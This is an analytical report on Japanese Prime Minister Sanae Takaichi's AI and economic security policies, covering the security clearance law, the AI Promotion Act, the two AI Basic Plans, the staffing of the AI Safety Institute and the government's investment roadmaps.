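# Sanae Takaichi on AI strategy, economic security and Japan's AI Basic Plan

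## How Takaichi came to AI policy through economic security

Sanae Takaichi has been Prime Minister of Japan since October 2025. In that role she chairs the AI Strategy Headquarters, a body of all Cabinet ministers that draws up the national plan for artificial intelligence. She came to AI policy through economic security, which is policy that protects a country from harm or pressure through trade, technology and supply chains. From August 2022 to October 2024 she was minister for both economic security and science and technology, so she was responsible for secrecy rules for chip suppliers as well as guidelines for chatbots.

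### Career

Takaichi trained at the Matsushita Institute of Government and Management, a private school for future leaders that Panasonic's founder set up. She won a seat in the lower house of Japan's parliament in 1993 and later joined the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). Her first Cabinet post, in 2006, included science and technology policy. She then ran the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which oversees telecoms and broadcasting, from 2014 to 2017 and again from 2019 to 2020, according to the Wikipedia article *Sanae Takaichi*. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida made her economic security minister on 10 August 2022.

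She narrowly lost the LDP leadership to Shigeru Ishiba in 2024, won it on 4 October 2025 and became Prime Minister on 21 October. The Diet designated her Prime Minister again after the general election of 8 February 2026.

### Economic security and her record as minister

Japanese officials describe economic security using two terms. Strategic autonomy means not depending too heavily on any one country or company for something essential. Strategic indispensability means making or knowing something that other countries cannot easily do without.

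Semiconductors illustrate both autonomy and indispensability. A Japanese carmaker that cannot get foreign chips has to stop production, and KDDI Research (2026), the research arm of a telecoms group, counts the chip shortage among the supply-chain risks behind Japan's recent legislation. Plants at home and second suppliers abroad make Japan more autonomous. Japan is indispensable because its firms make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chipmakers use to print circuits, so a country that cut Japan off from chips would put its own chip industry at risk.

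The Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 turned these ideas into four schemes, listed in the Cabinet Secretariat's slides on the *Bill on the Protection and Use of Critical Economic Security Information* (2024): stable supplies of critical goods, protection of essential infrastructure services, state support for developing critical technologies, and secrecy for sensitive patent applications. The Diet had passed the Act a few months before Takaichi took office, and her job was to implement it. In September 2022 the Cabinet adopted guidelines for the critical-technology scheme, and their list of candidate fields included AI and machine learning.

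She also had to fix a gap in the Act, because its infrastructure scheme did not cover port operators. In July 2023 a ransomware attack stopped the container terminal at Nagoya. According to the Cabinet Secretariat's *Sixth Economic Security Promotion Council* (2024), the transport minister reported on the failure at a meeting of ministers in January 2024, and Takaichi then presented the next steps for the scheme. An amendment followed that spring.

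As science minister, Takaichi spoke about AI itself mostly in short opening remarks to the AI Strategy Council, the government's panel of outside experts. In August 2023 she noted that the US government had asked leading developers for voluntary safety commitments, and that four US companies had founded an industry body for safe development. She concluded, according to the Cabinet Office's *Fourth AI Strategy Council* (2023), that Japan should act in step with the other major countries. That December she told the council that the government had secured about 300 billion yen for AI in a supplementary budget. According to the *Seventh AI Strategy Council* (2023), she promised to handle risks while building up development and use.

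The AI Safety Institute (AISI), which evaluates AI models and writes safety guidance, opened on 14 February 2024. Two weeks later, Takaichi asked the ministries to lend it staff as well as give it advice, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *First AISI Liaison Meeting* (2024). The institute was a modest operation whose first director, Akiko Murakami, kept her executive job at an insurance company.

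On 2 August 2024 Takaichi opened a study group on AI rules. She said Japan had relied on guidelines because they adapt quickly, but now had to examine its approach, "including whether legislation is needed" (author's translation). She added that in several surveys many people, in Japan and elsewhere, wanted some regulation of AI. The Cabinet Office's minutes, *First AI System Study Group* (2024), record one expert's remark that foreign companies moved on to other topics when told that Japan's guidelines carried no penalties. The same expert still wanted to keep hard law to a minimum for now because it might hurt Japan's competitiveness. Takaichi left office two months later, before the group had reported.

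### The 2024 security clearance law

Her largest piece of legislation as minister concerned security clearances, which a government grants to people it has decided it can trust with classified information. The opposition lawmaker Ayaka Shiomura pointed out in *Plenary Debate*, a speech in favour of the new bill, that Japan already issued clearances under its 2013 secrets law, but only for diplomacy, defence, counter-terrorism and counter-espionage. Information about a weak point in a chip supply chain did not fit easily into any of those fields.

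Takaichi's case for a clearance law was largely commercial. Without one, Japanese companies risked missing sensitive contracts, including contracts with allied countries in advanced chips and cybersecurity. "We must get legislation for this," she said in an interview published by The Japan Times (2023). In *Early Passage of the Bill* (2024), the business federation Keidanren and the Japan Chamber of Commerce and Industry asked the Diet to pass the bill soon, arguing that clearances would let firms join more international research, which could help preserve Japan's indispensability. The Diet passed the law in May 2024, with votes from the main opposition party.

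The law covers government-held information that passes three tests, according to the Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act* (2024). The information must concern the protection of critical infrastructure or of supply chains for critical goods, it must not be public, and a leak must threaten national security enough to justify special secrecy. A plan for defending a power grid against cyberattack would be a typical candidate. Each designation lasts up to five years, and agencies can renew it, in principle up to a total of thirty years.

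Suppose an agency wants to show such a plan to an engineer at an electricity company:

1. The company proves that it meets the government's security standards and signs a contract with the agency.
2. The engineer receives a written notice. The Cabinet Office's *Notice on the Conduct of the Suitability Assessment* tells candidates that they may refuse and that nobody will ask why.
3. If the engineer consents, the Cabinet Office investigates seven topics: links to activities that could harm critical infrastructure or supply chains (with some details of family members), criminal and disciplinary record, past mishandling of information, drug use, mental illness, drinking and finances.
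4. The agency decides whether there is a risk of a leak. A clearance lasts ten years, and other agencies can rely on the same investigation.

Leaking the information or obtaining it by illicit means carries up to five years in prison. For more sensitive economic secrets, the government can use the 2013 law, which has a maximum sentence of ten years.

Critics objected to the scope of the vetting and the expansion of secrecy. Peace Forum (2024), a peace-movement federation, argued that the bill extended secrecy to far more civilians, including university researchers, and could violate privacy, press freedom and the public's right to know. Vetting was supposed to require free consent, but the federation pointed out that an employer who punishes a worker for refusing faces no criminal penalty.

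The government responded by barring investigators from asking about beliefs, lawful political activity or union work. An employee's boss does not handle the answers, and the company may not use the result in staff appraisals (Cabinet Office, *Suitability Assessment*, 2024). Takaichi acknowledged that the new system would probably reach more private employees than the old one had, and in July 2024 she asked an advisory panel how to protect their privacy (*Second Advisory Council on Critical Economic Security Information*, 2024). A lower-house committee had already urged the government to consider guidelines against unfair transfers and dismissals (*Supplementary Resolution*, 2024).

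These rules address the complaint about intrusive questions better than the one about consent. Clearance is voluntary on paper, but KDDI Research expects it to become a condition for winning government contracts. If that happens, an engineer who refuses may have to give up a role, despite the assurances in the notice.

The law requires the government to report to the Diet every year, and a records inspector checks how agencies designate, mark and store secret information. The inspector published a first set of findings in *Report on Measures Taken by the Independent Public Records Inspector* (2026). However, the inspector is part of the Cabinet Office, which also runs the vetting.

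The law took effect on 16 May 2025, more than seven months after Takaichi had left the ministry. By the end of that year, nine agencies had made 20 designations and two had vetted 18 people. Officials with clearance under the 2013 law do not need a second one, which explains the low number of people vetted. Takaichi had based her case for the law on companies, but none of the 18 worked for one, according to the Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Report on Designations and Assessments* (2026).

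### AI and technology in two leadership races

Takaichi ran in the 2024 leadership race while still a minister. Her publisher promoted a book she had edited, *Kokuryoku Kenkyu* ("Research on National Power"), as the likely foundation of her pledges. The book grew out of a study group she ran for lawmakers and experts, and she wrote three chapters on strengthening the country as a whole. The publisher's notice, *Basis for Her LDP Leadership Pledges* (2024), lists the book's six kinds of national power in this order: economic, diplomatic, intelligence, defence, technological and human. AI has no heading of its own in the notice.

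A year later she added a funding mechanism to the framework. In the week of the vote, the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, put the same questions to the candidates. *LDP Leadership Election*, by Walters and Tsujihiro, contains her written answers with an English translation. She began with weak growth, writing that Japan's economy could grow by only about 0.5 per cent a year, against roughly 2 per cent for the United States. Her remedy was "crisis management investment", which she defined as the state "proactively providing financial support to essential sectors" to reduce national risks. She named economic security, food, energy, health, disaster prevention and defence. The funding would cover a technology from development through capital investment to commercial sale. A note lists thirteen industries that stood to benefit, with AI first and semiconductors second.

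The argument depends on the inference that because these fields are essential for lowering risk, they will also produce growth. This is plausible for AI, where demand is rising anyway, but weaker as a general rule, since a country can need something badly and still make it at a loss. The list of fields is also so broad, running from shipbuilding to nuclear fusion, that it gives little help in deciding what to leave out. Takaichi did promise to watch the bond market and to reduce public debt relative to the size of the economy.

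Her rival Yoshimasa Hayashi, answering the same questions, treated AI mainly as a way to save labour and raise profits. Takaichi treated it as an industry for the state to build, and she also mentioned AI weapons among the new forms of warfare Japan had to prepare for. On the campaign trail she said more simply that "the key is economic strength," and promoted tax benefits and payments to households, as Bloomberg reported in *Takaichi Touts Tax Cuts, Cash Payouts in Japan Ruling Party Race* (2025).

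Both platforms carried over into government, with some rearranging. Her *Policy Speech by Prime Minister TAKAICHI Sanae to the 221st Session* (2026) has a heading for each of the six powers from the 2024 book, with technology now second. As a candidate, she had argued that AI was both crisis-management investment and growth investment. The Cabinet Office's summary *Current Initiatives of the Takaichi Government* (2026) separates the two, putting economic security and cyber defence under crisis-management investment and AI under growth investment.

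On 7 November 2025, less than three weeks into the job, she also ordered a review of her old statute, the Economic Security Promotion Act. The Japan Times (2025) quoted her as saying that Japan faced "the most challenging and complex economic security situation in the post-war period". *Japan considers amending Economic Security Promotion Act as geopolitical risks rise* (MLex, 2025) linked the review to competition in AI and quantum computing.

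### The AI Promotion Act and the AI Strategy Headquarters

The study group that Takaichi opened in August 2024 finished its work after she had left her post. Her successor, Minoru Kiuchi, told the *14th AI Strategy Council* (2025) that the group's interim report of February 2025 was the starting point for a bill. The Diet passed the bill as the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September.

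Japan's AI law is meant to promote AI. A draft *Outline of the AI Bill* (2025) starts from the principle that Japan should keep the ability to develop AI at home and make its AI industry more competitive, which amounts to strategic autonomy. The outline also calls for transparency and a leading Japanese role in international cooperation. It assigns responsibilities to the state, local governments, research bodies, businesses and the public, and requires the government to write a national AI Basic Plan.

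Companies' main duty under the Act is to cooperate. The government writes guidelines in line with the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's effort to agree on rules for advanced AI. It can also gather information, investigate problems and give businesses guidance and advice, according to slides by Kiuchi (2025), in *Japan's Latest Science and Technology Policy*. The Act contains no fines or other penalties, though a company that ignores the advice risks its reputation and remains subject to other laws, including those on copyright and personal data. So the Act doesn't solve the problem that the expert had described to Takaichi's study group, that foreign companies lose interest once they hear that nothing is enforceable. Kiuchi said that officials had begun preliminary work on two subjects for investigation, AI in recruitment and sexual deepfakes, before the new system was running, as JST, a public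 research-funding agency, reported in *AI Strategic Headquarters launched with Minoru Kiuchi in charge* (2025).

The AI Strategy Headquarters heads this system. The Prime Minister chairs it, and every Cabinet minister is a member. A minister for AI strategy prepares its work and coordinates the ministries, which propose measures in their own fields. Kiuchi, the first to hold that post, was also minister for economic security, so one person still handled both subjects after Takaichi's departure.

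The AI Strategy Headquarters first met on 12 September 2025, under Ishiba, for twenty minutes. Thirteen ministers spoke. The defence minister said that AI now decided the course of battles, and the internal affairs minister mentioned warnings that humans could lose control of it. Kiuchi promised to review the plan at least once a year. Ishiba then told the ministers to start drafting it under four headings: using AI, creating it, making it more trustworthy and working alongside it. The Cabinet Office's minutes, *First AI Strategy Headquarters* (2025), show that the ministers approved the prepared drafts unchanged.

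Takaichi took over as chair less than six weeks later, when the plan was still a draft. Four of Ishiba's ministers, including Kiuchi, stayed in her first Cabinet and so kept their seats at the Headquarters.

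## The two AI Basic Plans and what she ordered

The AI Strategy Headquarters approved Japan's first AI Basic Plan at a ten-minute meeting on 19 December 2025. Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, presented the draft, and the ministers accepted it unchanged, along with guidelines on the proper development and use of AI. The Cabinet Office's minutes also contain remarks by twelve ministers and a vice-minister, mostly about AI projects in their own ministries.

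Takaichi spoke last and gave seven instructions. They are better evidence of what she wanted than the plan, which other people had written. Yoshimasa Hayashi, the internal affairs minister and her former rival for the party leadership, thanked the Cabinet Office secretariat and the panel of outside experts who wrote it. The panel had 16 members and was chaired by Yutaka Matsuo, a professor at the University of Tokyo. Its November minutes list lawyers, academics, the director of AISI, and executives from Sony, NEC, the cloud company Sakura Internet and the start-up Sakana AI, so some of the people advising on AI investment worked for companies that might receive it. An outline from Ishiba's time as Prime Minister already had the plan's four-part structure and its slogan, which officials translate as "the most AI-friendly country in the world".

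### The seven instructions

Takaichi told the ministers that AI "determines our country's national strength" (author's translation). She then asked them to do the following:

1. Make full use of GENAI, the government's own generative AI service, and open it to more than 100,000 officials from May 2026.
2. Build AISI up towards 200 people, on the British scale, with staff from every ministry, industry and universities.
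3. Develop a general-purpose Japanese foundation model for physical AI. A foundation model is a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, in this case tasks for robots.
4. Develop and introduce AI services that solve social problems, using more than 400 billion yen from the latest economic package, and sell them abroad.
5. Hold an AI summit in Japan as early as possible.
6. Promote public and private AI investment as crisis-management investment. The government would put in more than 1 trillion yen "for the time being" and create new tax breaks.
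7. Produce a fuller plan by the summer of 2026, with investment targets, regulatory reform, training, a data strategy and a roadmap for public and private investment.

### The first plan and its missing targets

The Cabinet adopted the plan on 23 December. The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) starts from the view that Japan lags behind even some smaller economies in AI investment and development, and that low use of AI is a major cause. Practical use helps research because a hospital that uses AI, for example, finds out where the technology fails and collects data that developers need.

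This is why the first of the plan's four pillars is to use AI, beginning with the government's own staff. The second is to create it, by building data, computing power, models and applications in Japan. The third is to make AI more trustworthy through AISI, guidelines and international rules. The fourth is to work alongside AI, which covers retraining, schools, copyright and who pays when an AI system causes an accident.

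Press reports before the plan's adoption described firmer goals than the final version contains. Jiji Press' *Japan Aims to Raise Public AI Use to 80 Pct* (2025) described a draft with targets of raising the share of the public using AI to 50 per cent and eventually to 80 per cent, and of attracting about 1 trillion yen in private investment. None of these figures is in the adopted plan or in a draft that the Cabinet Office released before the adoption. The government promised to set "appropriate benchmarks" later. Takaichi also gave a figure of 1 trillion yen, but hers was for public money and comes from her instructions rather than the plan.

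Officials added a late clause to the plan saying that AISI should "immediately" grow to about twice its size, with the British AI Security Institute and its staff of about 200 as a benchmark. AISI had about 30 people, so doubling it meant about 60. Takaichi chaired the meeting that approved this plan on the same day she ordered an institute of 200 people.

### What the second plan changed

The Headquarters approved the second plan on 10 July 2026 and the Cabinet adopted it four days later, so Takaichi got her summer revision on time. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, had complained in June that the government allowed less than a week for comments on the draft. It asked for about a month and said it had made a similar complaint about the December guidelines.

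*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) gives agentic AI, which plans a task, carries it out, checks the result and tries again, as the main reason for the revision. The first plan mentioned AI agents as a new technology. Six months later, the government described them as a foundation on which whole operations in industry, administration and even national security were beginning to run.

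The government's answer is AI transformation, or AX. The first plan used the term only in one item about company management, but the second applies it to the whole of society. For example, a town hall that gives its clerks a chatbot but still processes forms by hand has adopted AI, but under AX it would redesign the procedure so that residents can apply online and software can process their applications.

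The second plan also narrows the industrial strategy to two kinds of AI, vertical and physical. Vertical AI serves a single industry or task. According to Cabinet Office slides from July 2026, developers build it by training a general model further on an industry's data, or connecting it to that data, and then fitting the result into daily work. MUFG Bank and Sakana AI, for example, have built a corporate lending system that drafts loan approval papers, organises information and runs financial simulations, and they are testing it on real cases. Physical AI acts through robots and other machines. Under the plan, vertical AI records what experienced workers know, and physical AI can later use those records in a factory or shipyard.

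This is a reasonable choice for a country that has fallen behind in general models but has a broad industrial base. According to the slides, some fairly small specialised models already beat large commercial ones in their own field. But a vertical system still needs a general model underneath, and a company that adapts a foreign model depends on its supplier. The plan addresses this through AI sovereignty, which means being able to choose, run and replace AI systems without relying too much on one supplier.

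In her remarks on 10 July, published by the Prime Minister's Office, Takaichi named three areas for concentrated investment in vertical AI: fields that can make industry more competitive, such as AI robotics; work with labour shortages; and strategic fields such as defence and cybersecurity. She also promised that the government would review the AI Promotion Act and strengthen AISI. The second plan goes further than the first on both points, committing the government to "proactively and continuously" reviewing the Act and assigning AISI to evaluate frontier AI that could threaten national security.

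### The revision due at the end of 2026

The second plan had called for a new team in the Cabinet Secretariat to coordinate AI and digital reform across ministries. On 22 October, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara opened the first meeting of the AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council. He set three priorities for an interim summary by the end of the year and left "strengthening AI governance" until after New Year. A week later, at the Council on Economic and Fiscal Policy, Takaichi told Furukawa, by then the minister handling AI policy, to present a concrete picture of AX by the end of the year and revise the AI Basic Plan, which would produce its third version.

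| Due | Task | Minister |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Picture of government, industry and daily life in 2030 after AX | Furukawa |
| End of 2026 | Principles for regulatory and structural reform | Furukawa |
| End of 2026 | Action plan for introducing AI faster, especially where workers are scarce | Akazawa |
| End of 2026, on Takaichi's order | Revised AI Basic Plan | Furukawa |
| No date | Review of the AI Promotion Act and further strengthening of AISI | Furukawa |
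| "Promptly" after New Year | Details of stronger AI governance, then changes to related plans | Not named |

The two sets of orders are compatible, but they leave some doubt about when the Basic Plan will be revised. Takaichi's sentence begins with the deadline, which in Japanese most naturally applies to both the picture and the revision. Kihara expected changes to "related plans" to follow the work on governance in 2027. If both timetables hold, the government will revise the plan in December, before it settles its governance policy, and will probably have to amend the plan again.

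### What had happened by late 2026

GENAI is the clearest success. Takaichi had asked for more than 100,000 users, and by July the service had reached 180,000 government employees, a scale the Cabinet Office calls the largest in Japan's public sector. The Digital Agency argued in slides from February that if the government wants companies to use AI and invest in it, it must first show safe and active use itself. The next steps are to extend GENAI to regional offices, add agentic AI and Japanese models, and release the software as open source so that local governments can use it. The second plan has no data on how often officials use the service or whether their work has improved.

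The second, fuller plan she ordered was also finished on time, but it lacks some of what she had asked for. It covers data, training and regulatory reform, but has no investment roadmap of its own. Its investment figures are in a footnote and come from a June meeting of two other councils.

The government had a robotics strategy by March 2026 but no finished foundation model for physical AI to present in July. That month, Takaichi again told Ryosei Akazawa, the economy minister, to build a Japanese development base. The 400 billion yen for AI services was already in the economic package when she gave the order. The second plan lists fields and subsidies for such services but gives no figures for results. The summit still had no date in July, and Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates had announced they would host in 2027 and 2028. The public investment was continuing under a new budget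 framework.

In the first plan, the government promised to seek changes to the rules on consent for using personal data, and the Diet passed the amendment in 2026. Companies will be able to share personal data without consent if the recipients use it only for AI development that counts as compiling statistics. Those who break the conditions will face penalties.

The wider aim is to catch up, but the government concedes in the second plan that the gaps in AI use and private investment between Japan and other growing countries "had in fact widened by 2025". In surveys for the internal affairs ministry, the share of people who had used generative AI rose quickly in Japan between 2023 and 2024, from 9.1 to 26.7 per cent, but in the United States it rose from 46.3 to 68.8 per cent, so the gap grew from 37 percentage points to 42. The gap in private investment is far greater. *Expectations of AISI*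 (Saito, 2026) puts Japan's total for 2024 at $0.93 billion, against $109.08 billion in the United States.

These figures are from before Takaichi's policies could have had much effect, since the Cabinet adopted the first plan only on 23 December 2025. Newer figures on use are higher but hard to compare. Microsoft estimated that 22.5 per cent of people in Japan used generative AI in early 2026, which put the country 48th in the world, with the third-fastest growth. *Users Surge to 55 Per Cent* (2026), a report on a survey for the Cabinet Office's Consumer Commission, gives more than twice that share among people aged ten and over. The survey was online, so it probably missed many people who rarely use the internet. If the government had kept its target of 50 per cent, it would have met it according to the survey but missed it by a wide margin according to Microsoft's estimate, so a target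 is of little use unless the government also chooses how to measure it.

### AISI's staff and the testing of frontier models

AISI had 31 staff in April 2026, including people who also held posts elsewhere, according to the Cabinet Office's *Direction for Strengthening AISI* (2026). That was almost the same as when Takaichi gave her order. The institute had started recruiting quickly; AISI Japan's *Recruitment and Secondment Guide* (2025) came out a week after the December meeting. The Cabinet Office was also asking ministries to lend 13 people, three of them for security work. But in July the Cabinet Office's slides still described the doubling as a plan, and AISI's own overview from the same month gave no staff number.

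The April roadmap sets AISI targets of 60 staff in the first year and 100 by fiscal 2028. The second target is half the number Takaichi ordered. The British institute already had more than 200 staff and was aiming for 300. Funding is less of an obstacle than it was, because a supplementary budget provided 8.8 billion yen for strengthening AISI, compared with 380 million yen the year before.

On the last slide of the April document, the Cabinet Office frankly described how the shortage had limited AISI. AISI didn't have the resources to build its own evaluation tools or test models itself. It relied on the work of national research institutes and contractors such as NEC, and published some of that work under its own name. It did not check models for hidden backdoors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer users' opinions. It mainly wrote guides for companies.

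Takaichi's party had wanted much more. On the day of the December meeting, an LDP subcommittee published an emergency proposal to make AISI a body that developers around the world would commission to test frontier models before release. AISI would work with other institutions at first and later do the testing itself. The subcommittee also asked for 60 staff as a first step, salaries above civil service levels, and a supervisory role for the Cabinet Office. The institute is part of an agency overseen by both the economy ministry and the Digital Agency.

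The government adopted the staffing goal and the general idea of evaluation, but neither Basic Plan includes the goal of testing before release. The April document contains a weaker version, with money from the supplementary budget for a study of how to test frontier models in advance and for work towards a dedicated test facility. Officials were still considering the change in supervision, which needs a new law.

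The LDP's proposal would not have forced developers to submit models either, since they would have chosen whether to commission the tests. AISI signed a cooperation agreement with the American developer Anthropic on 29 October 2025, the day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited Takaichi. The two sides agreed to share information on evaluation and to develop tools and benchmarks. The April document's summary of the agreement doesn't mention access to unreleased models. Takaichi thanked Amodei for the cooperation on safety and said she hoped Anthropic would invest more in Japan.

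### Voluntary compliance and the review of the Act

The main objection to Japan's approach is that it relies on companies to comply voluntarily, since the AI Promotion Act has no penalties. The December guidelines ask companies to manage risks, be open about their systems and respect the owners of data. A developer that refused to let AISI examine a dangerous model would not break any specific rule on testing, and officials could do little more than advise it.

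The government calls its reply "responsible agile governance". In the second plan, it argues that AI changes too quickly for legislation alone to be enough, so the state should keep revising its rules and combine them with technical and organisational safeguards. For example, if a company's AI agent pays invoices, the rules would cover who is liable for a wrong payment, technical controls would stop the agent from exceeding a limit, and the company would make a named manager responsible for the agent. The LDP's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) has a similar idea in its table of contents, a shift from "the strength of regulation" to "the design of trust" (author's translation).

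This has some merit. The government rewrote its plan within seven months and committed to reviewing the Act less than a year after it came fully into force, while a detailed law written in 2025 might already have needed amending. But agile governance only works if the government learns about problems early, and in April its own safety institute couldn't test the models in question. More staff would help, but they would still need access to the models. The new rules on personal data also show that the government can move quickly without giving up penalties.

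On 10 July Takaichi said the government would review the Act and related rules, and strengthen AISI, "so that the government can evaluate high-performance AI" (author's translation). This suggests she did not think the existing arrangements were enough. She did not say whether developers should be legally required to submit their models.

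## Investment, electricity and dependence on the United States and China

The investment figures in the second AI Basic Plan come from Takaichi's wider growth strategy, which her government completed in July 2026. The strategy lists 17 fields in which the state will help companies invest: AI and semiconductors, digital technology and cybersecurity, telecoms, quantum technology, defence, aviation and space, the oceans, shipbuilding, materials, synthetic biology, medicine, energy, fusion, disaster prevention, ports, food technology, and content such as games and anime. Officials picked 62 products and technologies within these fields and drew up investment roadmaps for them.

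AI and semiconductors form a single field with three products. The Cabinet Office's *Reference Material on the Public-Private Investment Roadmaps* gives 23.1 trillion yen for vertical AI, 10.5 trillion for physical AI (mainly robots) and 68.0 trillion for the chips at the core of physical AI systems, all by fiscal 2040. The provisional English translation of the AI Basic Plan mistakenly makes all three sums appear to be for semiconductors. The three sums total 101.6 trillion yen, more than a quarter of the 370 trillion that the government projected for all 62 products on 24 June 2026. Several products in other fields also matter for AI.

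| Product | Projected investment (trillion yen) | By fiscal year | Priority item in November 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for physical AI systems | 68.0 | 2040 | Yes |
| Cloud services, data centres and batteries | 32.7 | 2035 | Yes |
| Vertical AI | 23.1 | 2040 | Yes |
| Physical AI, mainly robots | 10.5 | 2040 | Yes |
| Self-driving technology | 8.2 | 2040 | Yes |
| Next-generation nuclear reactors | 5.0 | 2040 | No |
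| Fusion | 3.1 | 2040 | No |

The last column comes from a draft action plan that the government presented on 6 November, according to *Draft Growth Plan Names 16 Priority Items* (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026). Officials chose the priorities for their expected effect on the economy or economic security, and may add more. The final plan is due at the end of the year, with investment totals and targets for each item.

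### Subsidies, tax breaks and the special account

The government relies mainly on funding companies' research, factories and first sales. It also offers tax breaks for research and for equipment that raises productivity. It wants to create early demand through procurement, and the digital minister told the June meeting that the state would be an early customer for Japanese cloud products, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes.

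Takaichi criticized the old system because ministries relied on supplementary budgets, which last a year and which companies cannot predict. A firm deciding whether to build a chip plant needs to know what support it will get in the fourth year as well as the first. She therefore created an investment frame within the budget, named "Strong and Prosperous Japan". Ministries can request money from it without a ceiling, normally based on a multi-year plan.

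On 1 October 2026 she announced that, starting with next year's budget, part of this money would go into a special account separate from the general budget, an idea she had outlined in June. On 6 November, in remarks published by the Prime Minister's Office, she explained where the money would come from. The Bank of Japan owns a large stock of exchange-traded funds, which it bought to support the economy. It has decided to sell them faster, and the extra profits will go into the account. Because the profits will arrive over several years, the government will borrow against them now with "bridging bonds" and repay the bonds as the profits come in.

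This gives companies more certainty, and the bonds have a named source of repayment. Japan Herald's *Japan plans major AI, chip and space investment push*, which summarises a Nikkei report, notes that the method also lets a heavily indebted government argue it is keeping fiscal discipline while spending more. However, the profits depend on share prices. The central bank also already passes most of its earnings to the government, so faster sales mostly bring forward money that the treasury could have expected later.

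### What the 370 trillion yen includes

Spread evenly over 15 years, 370 trillion yen is about 24.7 trillion a year. Keidanren's latest annual figure for private business investment in Japan is 125.3 trillion yen, so that is about a fifth of what companies already invest. The economy ministry's *Fourth Interim Report* (2025) gives a lower figure of 108 trillion yen for fiscal 2024, a record at the time, which brings the share closer to a quarter. The comparison is rough because the 370 trillion includes public money and a few investments abroad, and some of the roadmaps stop in 2033 or 2035.

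Adding the 24.7 trillion to the 125.3 trillion would be wrong. Officials asked leading companies and industry groups what they planned or expected to invest if the roadmaps went ahead, and added up the answers. Where there were too many companies to ask, or their plans did not run far enough ahead, officials extrapolated using market growth rates. They did not subtract what the companies would have spent without the policy. If a manufacturer had already decided on a 100 billion yen plant and a subsidy persuades it to spend 130 billion, this method counts all 130 billion, although the policy has added only 30 billion.

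The memory-chip maker Kioxia told the government in November that it planned to invest about 5 trillion yen in two Japanese sites by 2032, including its joint-venture partner's share. Demand for memory is so strong that Kioxia would probably build some of that without government help. Business investment in Japan had also risen for five years in a row, a trend that began well before Takaichi took office.

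The Cabinet Office has separately modelled the effect of the government's policies. If the strategy works fully, the model predicts about 410 trillion yen of extra private investment by fiscal 2040 and an economy of nearly 1,100 trillion yen a year. In her speech on 24 June, Takaichi cited the 410 trillion alongside the 370 trillion, which is a total of expected spending, not an estimate of what the policies would add.

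### Doubts about the cost and the choice of industries

The government has not said how much of the 370 trillion yen will be public money. The model assumes extra state spending of 10 trillion yen a year from fiscal 2027, after inflation, which would total 140 trillion yen by fiscal 2040. Some of this would replace spending that now goes through supplementary budgets, but the special account would be additional. FACTA's *The 370 Trillion Yen Growth Strategy Shaking Financial Markets* (2026) reports that the government withheld an actual figure because it feared a rise in long-term interest rates. The magazine also criticises the list of 62 products as a collection of every ministry's wishes.

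Members of Takaichi's growth council had doubts too. Noriko Endo, a professor at Waseda University, said the government could not force private companies to invest in fields it had chosen, and should limit itself to deregulating and creating other conditions for innovation. Miku Hirano, who runs the AI company Cinnamon, asked who would decide that a project had failed, and by what rule. Hirano said venture capitalists lose money on about three quarters of their start-ups and succeed because they drop the losers early. For crisis-management investment, Hirano wanted a different test, such as the share of a product made in Japan, because a lost industry can take decades to rebuild.

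Hirano also questioned the forecast for public debt. In the model, debt falls relative to the economy only if annual productivity growth, which has been about 0.5 per cent for over twenty years, rises above 1 per cent. In the AI Basic Plan, the government estimates that faster AI adoption would add 0.2 percentage points to productivity growth, so more than half of the increase would have to come from elsewhere. Yutaka Matsuo was more hopeful, saying that recent progress in AI agents and coding could increase AI's contribution.

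Other economists on the two councils thought the plan was, if anything, too small. Takuji Aida of Crédit Agricole put the sum at about 25 trillion yen a year, said this was possibly the minimum necessary, and warned against issuing too few bonds. The advisers had more objections to how the government would run the programme than to its size.

Takaichi replied to the doubts on 21 July. She said people had called past industrial policy bureaucrat-led and asked whether the government could pick winners, but this time "industry, academia and government worked the policy out together" (author's translation). The working groups held 54 meetings with 186 participants. According to the Prime Minister's Office, she also promised to keep debt falling relative to the economy and told the finance minister to prioritise measures that really promote growth and private investment. In June she had said the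 government would review spending that did little to attract investment.

Officials get better information by consulting companies, so her reply partly answers Endo. It is a weaker answer to Hirano, because companies that helped to choose the products have little reason to recommend ending support for them. Under the November draft, each field would have targets and regular reviews, but these would work as an exit rule only if someone had the authority to end a project. The lack of a ceiling on requests adds to the problem. In November Takero Doi, an economist at Keio University, said ministries were padding their bids for the investment frame.

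### Physical AI as the main bet

Physical AI receives less than half as much as vertical AI in the projection, but Takaichi usually counts it together with the chips it needs, for a total of 78.5 trillion yen. She argues that Japan has detailed data from its factories and other workplaces, strong machinery makers, and too few workers. In June she again promised a Japanese foundation model for robots in factories, logistics and care homes. She also promised to clarify the road rules for walking robots, which currently limit even trials on pavements.

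The government's targets for 2040 are about 10 million AI robots in use and a market of 20 trillion yen for Japanese companies, more than 30 per cent of the world total. Ten million robots in 14 years is an average of about 700,000 a year. According to July slides from the Cabinet Office, the 2025 figure for Unitree, one of China's leading makers, was 5,500 humanoid robots. The government's target covers more than humanoids, but Japan starts behind in humanoids. Of the nine humanoid models in the slides, five are American, three Chinese and one Norwegian. Toyota has put an American model to work in Canada.

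Japan is stronger in components, such as motors and the gears that control a robot's joints. Companies have begun to commit money, though on a much smaller scale than the roadmap's 10.5 trillion yen. Kawasaki Heavy Industries plans to invest about 140 billion yen in robots and physical AI by fiscal 2030, just over 1 per cent of that amount.

On 12 November 2026 Takaichi met companies working on physical AI and said that the technology "does not take people's jobs" (author's translation). She said it would let people and robots work side by side, relieve labour shortages, especially in the regions, and take over heavy or dangerous tasks. The companies asked for support from research to mass production, a Japanese AI base, a government scheme for pooling data, and several years of help for the first buyers, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

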